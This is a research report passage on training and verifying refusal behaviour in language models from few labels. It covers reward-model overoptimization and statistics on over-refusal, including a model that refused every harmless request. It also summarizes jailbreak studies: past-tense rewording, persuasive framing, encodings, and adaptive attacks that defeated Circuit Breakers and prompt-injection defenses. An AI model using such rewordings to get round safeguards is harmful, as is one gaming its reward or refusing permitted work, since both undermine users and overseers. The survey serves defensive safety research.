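The unsafe rates are averages over seven existing collections of harmful requests, most of them plainly worded. Nobody searched for prompts that would defeat the fine-tuned models. The harmless requests were everyday ones rather than ones that resemble harmful requests, so the table provides little evidence about over-refusal in difficult cases.

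Before the experiment, all four models already gave safe answers to about 95% or more of the harmful requests. SafeSteer removed about two thirds of the remaining failures in the Qwen models, but only 23% in the smaller Llama and 6% in the larger one. The researchers also used 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts to find the direction, which the figure of 100 prompts doesn't include. They acknowledge that the method depends on an existing ability to refuse, which a model trained only to continue text would lack. SafeSteer therefore improved an existing restriction, while Bianchi and colleagues started with models that had hardly any.

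Fine-tuning on so little data can also easily damage a restriction. In one failed variant, Li, An and colleagues chose the 50 tokens from the original model's answers instead of the teacher's. For Llama-3-8B, most of the chosen tokens were formatting, such as line breaks, and after training the model's unsafe rate on one collection rose from 1% to 75%.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can also fail to refuse even when they have the ability. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a simple classifier on 256 examples to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse. In models that often complied with harmful requests, this estimate rose and stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

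The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. When they switched off the 3% of heads that most suppressed refusal, the share of harmful answers fell below 10%. This took no fine-tuning on safety examples, so these models evidently already had some ability to refuse.

Yin and colleagues also ranked 40,000 safety examples from WildJailbreak by the size of the drop each produced, then fine-tuned two reasoning models on the top 700.

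| Model and test prompts | Unsafe before | After 700 examples | After 40,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B, plain | 32.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| R1-7B, plain | 31.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| R1-8B, adversarial | 19.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| R1-7B, adversarial | 38.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |

Training on the 700 examples brought most of the improvement on both plain and adversarial prompts. Compared with training on the full dataset, it left two to three times as many unsafe answers to plain prompts and three to six times as many to adversarial ones, so the larger dataset helped more against adversarial prompts. The adversarial prompts came from the same collection as the training examples and were not adaptive attacks.

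Yin and colleagues compared their selection with larger sets of 5,600 and about 21,600 examples, but not with 700 random ones, so it is hard to say how much the ranking helped. They found that the models' reasoning barely suffered, but don't report over-refusal rates alongside these results, so some of the gain could come from refusing more requests of every kind.

### How much of the data came from people

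The datasets in these experiments contain few human judgments. Bianchi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write the safe answers and turn the harmful questions into instructions. They reviewed the answers, but in their appendix they mention checking only "several examples" of the finished pairs. Li, Yu and colleagues used Google's Gemini to write the harmless look-alikes and their answers. A professional annotator later checked 200 of the look-alikes and accepted 91%. Such checks catch bad examples, but they don't make each example a human judgment about how the model should behave.

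Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, also relied on a model's answers, but wanted ones that were both safe and informative. They collected 800 from GPT-4, covering four kinds of harm. GPT-4 refused outright about 75% of the time, so they had to ask repeatedly. They also fine-tuned small add-ons to Mistral-7B on a much larger set of unsafe answers, to give it detailed knowledge of each kind of harm. They then used the 800 safe answers to train a router, which decides how to combine the add-ons at each token.

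On plain harmful requests, the share of safe answers rose from 17.4% to between 86.5% and 90.8%, depending on how many kinds of harm the add-ons covered. The version with add-ons for only the original four kinds averaged 87% on the 15 kinds it wasn't trained on, so the behavior carried over to new topics. However, the researchers report that fine-tuning Mistral-7B on the 800 safe answers alone produced safety scores comparable to the original model's. The effect of the same number of examples can therefore vary greatly with the other training data and how the training uses the examples.

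### Rule-Based Rewards, with 518 labelled answers

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to teaching refusals from a few hundred human judgments. They broke a written safety policy into simple statements about an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticizes the user. A grader language model estimates the probability that each statement is true.

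The researchers labelled these statements for 518 machine-written answers and used the labels to improve the grader's instructions by hand. Of these answers, 268 were to requests the model should fulfil, 132 to requests it should refuse briefly, and 118 to requests that call for a gentler refusal, such as those about self-harm. Each answer could need several yes-or-no labels, so the researchers made more than 518 judgments.

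The grader's estimates then became part of the reward in reinforcement learning:

R_total = R_helpful + Σ w_i · φ_i

R_helpful is an ordinary reward model's helpfulness score. Each φ_i is a number based on the grader's estimates, and w_i is its weight. Mu and colleagues used machine-written answers to set the weights so that a good refusal would score higher than a rude or rambling one, and both would score higher than forbidden content. They then trained the chat model on about 6,700 automatically gathered safety-related prompts.

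OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* presents rule-based rewards as a way to avoid extensive human data collection. In Mu and colleagues' first attempt at conventional training, the human ratings included too few low scores for unnecessary refusals. The resulting model refused every harmless request in the evaluation, and so achieved a perfect safety score.

After correcting the data, the researchers compared three models. The conventional model learned from human ratings of four answers to each safety prompt, far more than 518 ratings in total.

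| Safety training | Unsafe answers, internal test | Harmless requests refused, internal test | Unsafe answers to real users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 2.2% | 30.7% |
| Conventional human ratings | 1.0% | 15.6% | 0.2% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 6.1% | 5.1% | 4.0% |

The last column covers 790 prompts that people sent to chatbots and that an automatic classifier flagged as unsafe. Rule-Based Rewards removed most of the unsafe answers on these prompts. Conventional training made the model safer but caused much more over-refusal. The table's measurements rely on the same grader statements used to train the Rule-Based Rewards model, which could favor that model. Researchers on the team found the same pattern when they judged a separate set of answers without knowing which model had produced them. No one in these tests searched for prompts that would make the finished model give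 unsafe answers.

Mu and colleagues also tried conventional training with only 518 human-rated answers. The resulting model was slightly worse at both avoiding unsafe content and answering harmless requests than the one trained with Rule-Based Rewards. They call this a rough comparison because different people labelled the two datasets. The result suggests that a few hundred labels may be more useful for correcting a grader than for training a reward model directly.

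But that approach requires a capable grader. The largest one, about the size of GPT-4, judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest 43.8%. Most of the knowledge came from earlier training on a much larger scale, as with the pretrained networks that Yoon and colleagues used for images.

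## What theory and statistics say about a few hundred labels

### Why 100 labels can be enough

A pretrained network turns each picture into a list of features, such as shapes and textures, so labels for a narrow yes-or-no concept are needed only to identify the combination of features that matches it. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules for combining the features, and one of them is always right. The probability that a rule that is wrong on more than 10% of pictures agrees with the labels on 100 randomly drawn pictures is less than 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. The probability that at least one such rule agrees with all 100 labels is therefore under 3%.

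With a million candidates, 66 more labels would give the same assurance. Greater accuracy requires more labels. With 1,000 candidates, ruling out every rule that is wrong more than 1% of the time takes about 1,050. These numbers are only an illustration, because real networks can learn any of a continuous range of rules. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) proves that better pretrained models need fewer examples to learn a new task. This fits the bedroom experiment by Yoon and colleagues, in which the network without pretraining did poorly.

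The calculation assumes that later pictures come from the same source as the labelled ones. Someone who searches for failures breaks that assumption.

### From one example to the square root of the dimension

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the number of examples a classifier needs with and without an attacker. In their simplest model, an input x is a list of d numbers, like the brightness values of a picture's pixels. Its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

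x ~ N(y·θ, σ²I)

Inputs labeled +1 scatter around a center θ and the others around −θ, with independent random noise of standard deviation σ in each of an input's d numbers. The length of θ is about √d, so a typical entry of θ is about 1 in size. The noise is larger, with σ = c·d^(1/4) for a small constant c.

No single number predicts the label reliably, but a classifier can add up weak evidence from all d of them. One labelled example is enough to build a classifier that, with high probability, is wrong at most 1% of the time. It multiplies that example by its label and compares new inputs with the result.

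The attacker may then change every number in an input by up to ε. The robust error is the share of new inputs for which some allowed change leads to a wrong answer. Schmidt and colleagues proved that if θ is drawn at random from N(0, I) and

n ≤ c₂ · ε²√d / log d

then any learning algorithm that sees n examples has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is almost as bad as guessing. Here c₂ is a constant that doesn't depend on d. They also proved that about ε²√d examples, times another constant, are enough. For values of ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, a classifier that averages that many examples has a robust error of at most 1% with high probability.

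The lower limit holds because a few noisy examples give the learner only a weak estimate of θ. When n is small, every entry of this estimate is smaller than ε, so the attacker can subtract the estimate from inputs labelled +1 and add it to inputs labelled −1. Given only the n examples, both classes then have the same distribution, centered on zero, so no rule can tell them apart, whatever the algorithm or the size of the network. The same change works against every classifier, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one is in use.

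A color picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and the square root of that is about 443. Under the theorem, the number of examples needed grows with this square root, so a picture with four times as many pixels needs about twice as many examples. The 443 is not an estimate of the labels needed, because the theorem does not specify the constants and real pictures are not random noise around two centers.

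The number of examples needed depends on the type of data. In a second model, every number is either +1 or −1, and the attacker may change each by less than 1. Rounding each number back to +1 or −1 undoes the attack, so one example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar step helped with handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but not with CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against attacks resisted them almost perfectly on its training pictures, but its accuracy on new pictures was 47% under attack and about 87% otherwise.

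The theorem also concerns small changes to an input, whereas rewording a prompt can produce an entirely different picture. It therefore applies most directly when a user can edit a picture before a filter sees it. It neither proves nor rules out a similar gap for prompts.

Two later papers consider how many examples suffice for every possible distribution of data, and they show that an attacker raises this number by at most a constant factor. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proves this for cases where some available rule is never fooled, and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proves it without that condition. The number grows with the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way. For the linear rules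 in the first model, the VC dimension is d, which is already far more than √d, so the results don't conflict. The attacker makes such a difference in Schmidt and colleagues' data because those data are unusually easy to classify without one. Both proofs assume that the developer knows every change an attacker might make and can train against it, but nobody has a list of every way to reword a prompt.

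### Whether unlabelled data or pretraining closes the gap

The extra examples don't all need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained a classifier on a few labelled examples, used it to guess labels for many unlabelled ones, and trained a second classifier on the guesses. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, this method needs only as many human labels to reach robust accuracy as ordinary accuracy requires. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) contains a similar proof for the case of a single labelled example.

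Carmon and colleagues then added 500,000 unlabelled pictures to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10. Accuracy under their strongest attack was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier method they tested with the labelled pictures alone. But the second classifier has to be trained against attacks. When they trained it in the ordinary way on the same pictures, it was 96.4% accurate without an attack and 0% under one.

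Models inherit weaknesses as well as knowledge from pretraining. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, found that classifiers fine-tuned from networks pretrained on ImageNet inherit those networks' vulnerability to small changes in an image. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a result that helps explain why. If a developer trains only a new last layer, an attack must fail when it moves an image's features by less than their distance from the boundary between classes. The pretrained network determines how far a small change moves the features, and the labels determine only where the boundary lies. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that the vulnerability of pretrained networks correlates strongly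 with that of classifiers built on them in this way.

Yoon and colleagues retrained the whole network, not just the last layer, but they started from an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. Their reward models probably inherited some of that network's vulnerability, though they didn't test this.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that learn a new classification task from examples in their input. For data similar to Schmidt and colleagues', Kumano proved that a simplified transformer pretrained against attacks approaches the lowest possible robust error on new tasks, using only unaltered examples. With ordinary pretraining, the same transformer falls short of that error on all but the simplest data, even with unlimited examples.

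In an experiment on photographs from categories the networks had not seen, networks with ordinary pretraining were 78.0% accurate without an attack and 23.8% accurate under one. Networks pretrained against attacks were 74.6% accurate without an attack and 62.4% accurate under one. But in one case that Kumano analyzed, robust accuracy still required a number of examples proportional to √d, while ordinary accuracy required only one.

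### Optimizing against an imperfect reward model

A reward model's mistakes can matter even without an attacker. Guidance and reinforcement learning push a model toward outputs that score well, including some that score well only because the reward model is wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when this push becomes too strong.

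A large reward model stood in for people because collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers from a language model, and smaller proxy reward models learned from its choices. The language model's answers were then optimized against a proxy and checked with the gold model. The two optimization methods were reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

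At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. If s is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized answers have moved from the original model's, the gold score followed

R(s) = s(α − βs) for best-of-n sampling

R(s) = s(α − β log s) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy and its training data. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at s = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt and then confirmed its prediction for 60,000. They attribute the decline mainly to answers that are out-of-distribution for the proxy, where its scores become less reliable.

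In Gao and colleagues' experiments, more training data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and repeating the same data four times did not help. That threshold doesn't apply directly to the experiments with 100 labels, because the proxies had to learn what makes an answer good across many kinds of request, a much broader concept than whether a photograph has a watermark.

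*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimization, but that each round helps less than the one before. Yoon and colleagues' three rounds of labelling for the tench pictures are a small example of such retraining.

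Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization brings no more real improvement and may do harm. They tested the dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people, and the curve fitted closely. It has no jump at 2,000 comparisons, so the threshold may be particular to Gao and colleagues' experiment. The logarithm also makes extra data a slow remedy. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, 500 times as many comparisons raise the theoretical limit on the gain by less than 40%.

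For guidance, a higher weight means stronger optimization. At the weights Yoon and colleagues used, guidance was still helping, since the actual share of malign pictures fell to about 1%. A developer who raised the weight further could pass the point where guidance works best without noticing, if the reward model's score kept rising as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### What a measured failure rate shows

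The restriction on stray text in Stable Diffusion left 31 malign pictures out of 2,500, or 1.24%. Another 2,500 pictures would probably give a slightly different count. Wilson's formula, which works well for low rates, gives the 95% confidence interval as

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.0124, n = 2,500 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 0.9% to 1.8%. It accounts only for sampling error on the one prompt that Yoon and colleagues tested, so the rate for a different prompt could lie far outside it.

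The failure rate can also be substantial even when a test finds no failures. If each output fails with probability p, 300 independent outputs all pass with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is 0.99%, so a perfect result on 300 outputs is still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n outputs without a failure is about 3/n. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this rule to ordinary software and finds that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure.

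Kaur calculates that a model that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time would still have a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a public test collection. Lowering that chance to 5% would take almost 3,000 prompts.

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 outputs if none fails, 473 if one fails and 628 if two do. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to certify automated controllers, notes that the number needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

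These formulas need a known number of independent trials, n, which published results don't always provide. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares developers' reports and finds that one scores each task over 30 attempts, while another uses 5 to 30, depending on the task. Neither the number of tasks nor the number of attempts can simply be used as n. A rate reported as 0% without a count may also be a small nonzero rate rounded down.

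### A hundred tries

At 1.24% per picture, the chance of at least one malign picture in 100 independent tries is

1 − (1 − 0.0124)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 71%

The chance would be about 60% at one end of the confidence interval and about 84% at the other. After 56 tries, a failure is more likely than not.

Repeated tries of a prompt aren't independent if they start from the same random noise, because the generator then produces the same picture each time. Repeated tries of a randomly chosen prompt also aren't independent when some prompts fail much more often than others. Suppose 2% of prompts fail 62% of the time and the rest never fail. The average failure rate is still 1.24%, but a user who picks one prompt at random and tries it 100 times has only about a 2% chance of seeing a failure. A user who tries 100 different prompts once each still has a 71% chance, and after finding a prompt that fails, can repeat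 it with a 62% chance of another failure each time.

Real systems show such differences between prompts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that for any one prompt, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. Averaged over many prompts, that chance shrinks more slowly because a few prompts hardly ever work. An average success rate therefore can't predict how often an attack with many tries will succeed.

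An attacker does better than someone trying prompts at random because each result can guide the next attempt. The attacker can vary prompts that almost work, and can try kinds of prompts other than those on which the developer measured the 1.24%. This is also optimization against the reward model, but the goal is to find malign pictures that it scores as benign. The attacker's success rate may therefore start at a different level and could exceed 1.24%.

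### Why verification takes more labels than teaching

Pretraining reduces the number of labels needed to teach a restriction, but not the number needed to verify it, because the 3/n rule depends only on how many outputs are checked. The table applies the rule to a person who labels one output per second, roughly Yoon and colleagues' speed, or one every 12 seconds, which is typical of Kim and colleagues' annotators when labeling nudity.

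| Failure rate to rule out | Outputs to check, if none fails | Time at 1 second each | Time at 12 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 50 minutes | 10 hours |
| One in a million | 3 million | 833 hours | 10,000 hours |

A classifier could do most of the checking, but its errors would limit the accuracy of the result. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pictures, a test of 3 million would leave people with about 30,000 false alarms to check, and they would never see the failures it missed.

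A developer would need at least 30,000 labels to show that the rate of stray text is below 1% for each of 100 kinds of prompt. That is 50 times the roughly 600 labels that Yoon and colleagues used to teach the restriction.

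## Tests of trained refusals with reworded and adversarial prompts

### Rewording that takes no skill

Putting a harmful request in the past tense was often enough to get past a trained refusal. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests in the past tense, up to 20 times each. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, gave unsafe answers to 1% of the direct requests. When the requests were in the past tense, it gave unsafe answers to 57% on the first try and 88% within 20 tries.

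Comparing 1% with the single-try rate of 57% is fairer, because extra tries raise the success rate of any attack. Refusals also held better for some requests than for others. If every refusal had a 57% chance of failing on each try, practically all 100 would have failed within 20 tries, but 12 never did. The 20-try success rate was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge, and 65% and 73% with two other judges.

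The same rewording raised the rate from 0% to 53% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama-3 8B. Putting requests in the future tense worked less well, with rates of 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or that models may treat questions about the past as harmless history. OpenAI's first reasoning models did little better. The rate for o1-preview was 78%, although many of its answers were less specific.

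The researchers then tried to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests. They used 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and mixed in ordinary conversations. They tested the model on the other 50 requests.

| Share of refusals in the added training data | Unsafe answers within 20 past-tense tries | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
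| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

All four repaired models learned from the same 394 refusals. Only the number of ordinary conversations changed, from about 19,000 in the 2% mix to about 900 in the 30% mix. A few hundred examples could therefore fix a weakness that remained after OpenAI's safety training, but how often the models refused harmless requests depended heavily on the rest of the data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion retested the repaired models only with tense changes, so the 0% doesn't show how they would respond to other kinds of rewording.

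In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared 20 kinds of rewording on the same 440 requests. They measured compliance, the share of requests for which a model gave substantial help, using a judge model that they had fine-tuned on human judgments. Many developers allow some of these requests, such as those for legal advice, so the compliance rate doesn't measure only help with serious crimes. In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Qwen3.5-27B, a downloadable model released in 2026, using 403 of the requests and 19 of the rewordings.

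| Rewording | Compliance, GPT-4o (2024) | Compliance, Qwen3.5-27B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 17.1% |
| Slang | 42% | 21.8% |
| Role play | 35% | 16.1% |
| Persuasive framing (five kinds) | 82–95% | 30.8–59.3% |
| Ciphers and other encodings (four kinds) | 0–46% | 0.5–16.4% |
| French | 32% | 15.6% |
| Tamil | 31% | 34.7% |

The two models come from different companies, so the table doesn't measure how much any one developer has improved. But persuasive framing, which takes no technical skill, had by far the largest effect on both. This is hard to see in the average over all the rewordings, which for Qwen3.5-27B was 25.4%, not far above the 17.1% for plain requests.

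Other rewordings affected some models much more than others. Translation into Malayalam, Tamil or Marathi changed GPT-4o's compliance by at most 4 percentage points but raised compliance by 55 to 60 points in Gemma 7B, a small Google model. Six of the eight models that Xie and colleagues tested with questions complied slightly less often with them than with instructions. Bianchi and colleagues found a gap in the same direction after training on questions.

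Barmina and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to give supportive refusals on five topics, including self-harm and weapons. They paired 7,019 harmful prompts with only 14 handwritten answers, reusing each answer for many prompts. On the reworded requests, the judge flagged 9 of the fine-tuned model's 22,971 answers, and the researchers found that none of the nine gave real help.

Barmina and colleagues got a very different result on XSTest, a collection of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts that resemble them. The fine-tuned model refused only 17.0% of the harmful prompts, down from 59.0% before fine-tuning. They think the model treated these prompts as outside the topics it had learned. The scoring may also contribute, because the first test counts answers that help and XSTest counts answers that refuse, so an answer that did neither would pass the first test but fail XSTest.

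### Why refusals miss reworded requests

Researchers usually attribute these failures to two causes proposed in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction. One such attack worked on 25% of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, but on none when Wei and colleagues reversed the added instructions so that they no longer conflicted with refusing.

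The second cause, mismatched generalization, is that a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. Pretraining covers many languages, formats and styles, while safety training uses a much smaller and less varied dataset. A model may therefore understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. The past-tense results fit this explanation, since every model tested could understand the past tense.

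Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger fixes neither problem, because the conflict between objectives comes from what developers train for, and larger models can understand more kinds of requests that the safety data don't cover. For example, GPT-4 could read requests in a common text encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't, and it answered some encoded requests that it refused in plain English. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern. Two of their four encodings made GPT-4o comply more often, while all four made the other seven models, which mostly failed to understand the requests, comply less often. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports more evidence for mismatched generalization from attacks that combine several techniques.

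In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism inside the network. They trained small language models on an artificial language in which every input combines a task with some content, and only certain combinations count as unsafe. This imitates ordinary requests, where "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". They then used three common safety fine-tuning methods to teach the models to refuse the unsafe combinations.

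All three methods made small changes to the weights that acted mainly on unsafe inputs. The changes moved these inputs toward the null space of a layer's weight matrix W, which is the set of activations x for which

W·x = 0

Multiplying an input in the null space by the layer's weights gives zero, so the layer can't process that input in the usual way. Safe and unsafe inputs therefore formed separate clusters in the activations, and the model refused inputs in the unsafe cluster.

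To imitate mismatched generalization, Jain and colleagues gave some tasks a second symbol that had the same meaning but never appeared in the safety data. Unsafe inputs written with these symbols produced activations closer to those of safe inputs. The weight changes from safety training then had little effect, and the model carried out the task. They supported these findings with similar analyses of Llama chat models, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions. The mechanism also fits Arditi and colleagues' finding that a model stops refusing when its refusal direction is suppressed, since a reworded request may fail to activate that direction.

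### Attackers who adapt to the defense

Training a model against one kind of attack can make it seem more robust than it is. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests. It refused all of them under every role-play attack they tried, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to do so. But when they tried 28 different attacks on each request, all of which required only the ability to send the model prompts, at least one attack worked on each request.

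A fixed set of test prompts has the same weakness, because the prompts worked on some earlier model and developers may since have trained against them or similar ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested GPT-4o with adversarial strings that other researchers had optimized on an older model, and these succeeded on 1% of requests. Rewording requests in the past tense succeeded on 65%, according to the same judge. The first test alone would have made GPT-4o's refusals look very robust.

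*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defenses had let through almost no attacks in their developers' own tests, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated search can also learn to fool the judge that scores the attacks.

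Three of the defenses work by fine-tuning a model on examples of attacks. One of these, Circuit Breakers, is meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers, but the adaptive attack succeeded on 100% of the requests. The other two, Meta SecAlign and StruQ, protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Their developers trained them in a similar way, although they don't restrict content. Meta SecAlign let through 2% of a public test's fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones, and StruQ failed in every case tested.

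Nasr and colleagues considered attackers who have the model's weights, attackers who see its probabilities, and attackers who see only its text. To attack Circuit Breakers, they used a second language model that proposed prompts and learned from the score each one received.

They gave the attacker a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computation that would take. For example, one standard search method, which needs the model's weights, makes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to optimize a single short string. The 100% for Circuit Breakers is therefore the share of requests for which a search eventually succeeded, and isn't comparable with GPT-4o's 57% on a single try.

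People were still better attackers than the automated methods. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants, who often had only limited feedback from the system. Together, the contestants broke every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search broke 69% of them. Having many contestants was an advantage, but a public system also faces many people at once.

### More examples or more varied ones

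Training a model on attacks helps it resist those same attacks, but not necessarily others. The developers of R2D2, another downloadable model, trained it against one automated method for finding adversarial strings, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that rewording requests in the past tense raised its rate of unsafe answers from 23% to 98%. Nasr and colleagues report that such training has made image classifiers truly robust only when it generated new attacks throughout, and only against the kinds of attack it used.

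Liang, Wang and colleagues tested this more systematically in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026). A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Their method, RASA, finds the experts that are more active when a jailbreak succeeds than when the model refuses a plainly worded version of the same request. It fine-tunes only those experts to refuse, then trains the router to treat the two versions of a request alike.

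The tests used three kinds of attack: obfuscated text, nested fiction and persuasion. The table shows how often Qwen3-30B, a 2025 model, gave harmful answers to requests it had not seen in training.

| Attacks used in training | Obfuscation | Fiction | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% | 91% |
| Obfuscation | 0% | 50% | 82% |
| Fiction | 98% | 0% | 81% |
| Persuasion | 100% | 94% | 0% |
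| All three | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each model trained on one kind of attack learned to resist that kind completely, even on new requests. This training mostly gave little or no protection against the other two kinds, though training on obfuscation cut the success of fiction by about half. The model in the last row had trained on every kind of attack in the test, so its results don't show general robustness. Liang and colleagues also trained a smaller model on all three attacks and tested it on a separate collection of harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to between 1% and 13% of them, but this test again used the same three attacks.

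More data of the same kind added little, since training on 25% to 50% of the available attack examples usually worked about as well as training on all of them. This suggests that a developer limited to a few hundred examples would gain more by covering more kinds of attack than by collecting more examples of one, though this doesn't solve the problem of attacks nobody has thought of yet.

Fine-tuning can appear to solve that problem by making the model refuse almost everything. After Liang and colleagues fine-tuned all of Qwen3-30B's weights on persuasion attacks alone, the model gave harmful answers to 1% of obfuscated requests and to none of those framed as fiction, but it also refused about 97% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The RASA version trained on all three attacks refused 24% of the harmless prompts, compared with 5% for the original model.

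Training data needs to cover a range of topics as well as attacks. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers and tested them on requests from other collections. With ordinary training, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of requests on topics that each made up less than 5% of the training data, compared with 16.5% on better-covered topics.

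Kumar and colleagues got better results from the same data by starting with pairs for which the untrained model's answer was already close to the safe one, then moving to harder pairs in three stages. This cut the two rates to 7.5% and 4.4%, with almost no over-refusal. It also lowered the average success rate of five jailbreak attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%. One of the five attacks adapted its prompts using the target model's probabilities, and another used a language model to rewrite them in response to the target's answers.

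Part of the improvement may come from training that affects more than the opening words of an answer. Ordinary safety training mainly affects the first few tokens, so an attacker who can choose how an answer begins may bypass the refusal. Kumar and colleagues measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with the new order. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate of attacks that supply the opening words fell from 60.0% to 23.5%.

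### Refusals learned from a few hundred examples

Nobody searched for prompts that would defeat the finished models in the small-data experiments with SafeSteer or in those by Bianchi and colleagues; Li, Yu and colleagues; Yin and colleagues; and Mu and colleagues. So the expectation that an adaptive attacker would defeat these models comes mostly from tests of models such as GPT-4o and Claude, whose developers used far more safety data.

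Liang and colleagues' experiments come closest to a direct test. Their training requests came from AdvBench, a public collection of about 500. They kept 100 for testing, which left at most about 400 to train on for each kind of attack. They then designed an attack specifically against RASA, in which the attacker has the model's weights and tries to steer requests away from the experts RASA had repaired. On the smaller model, this attack succeeded 85% of the time before any repair, 60% after ordinary fine-tuning and 12% after RASA.

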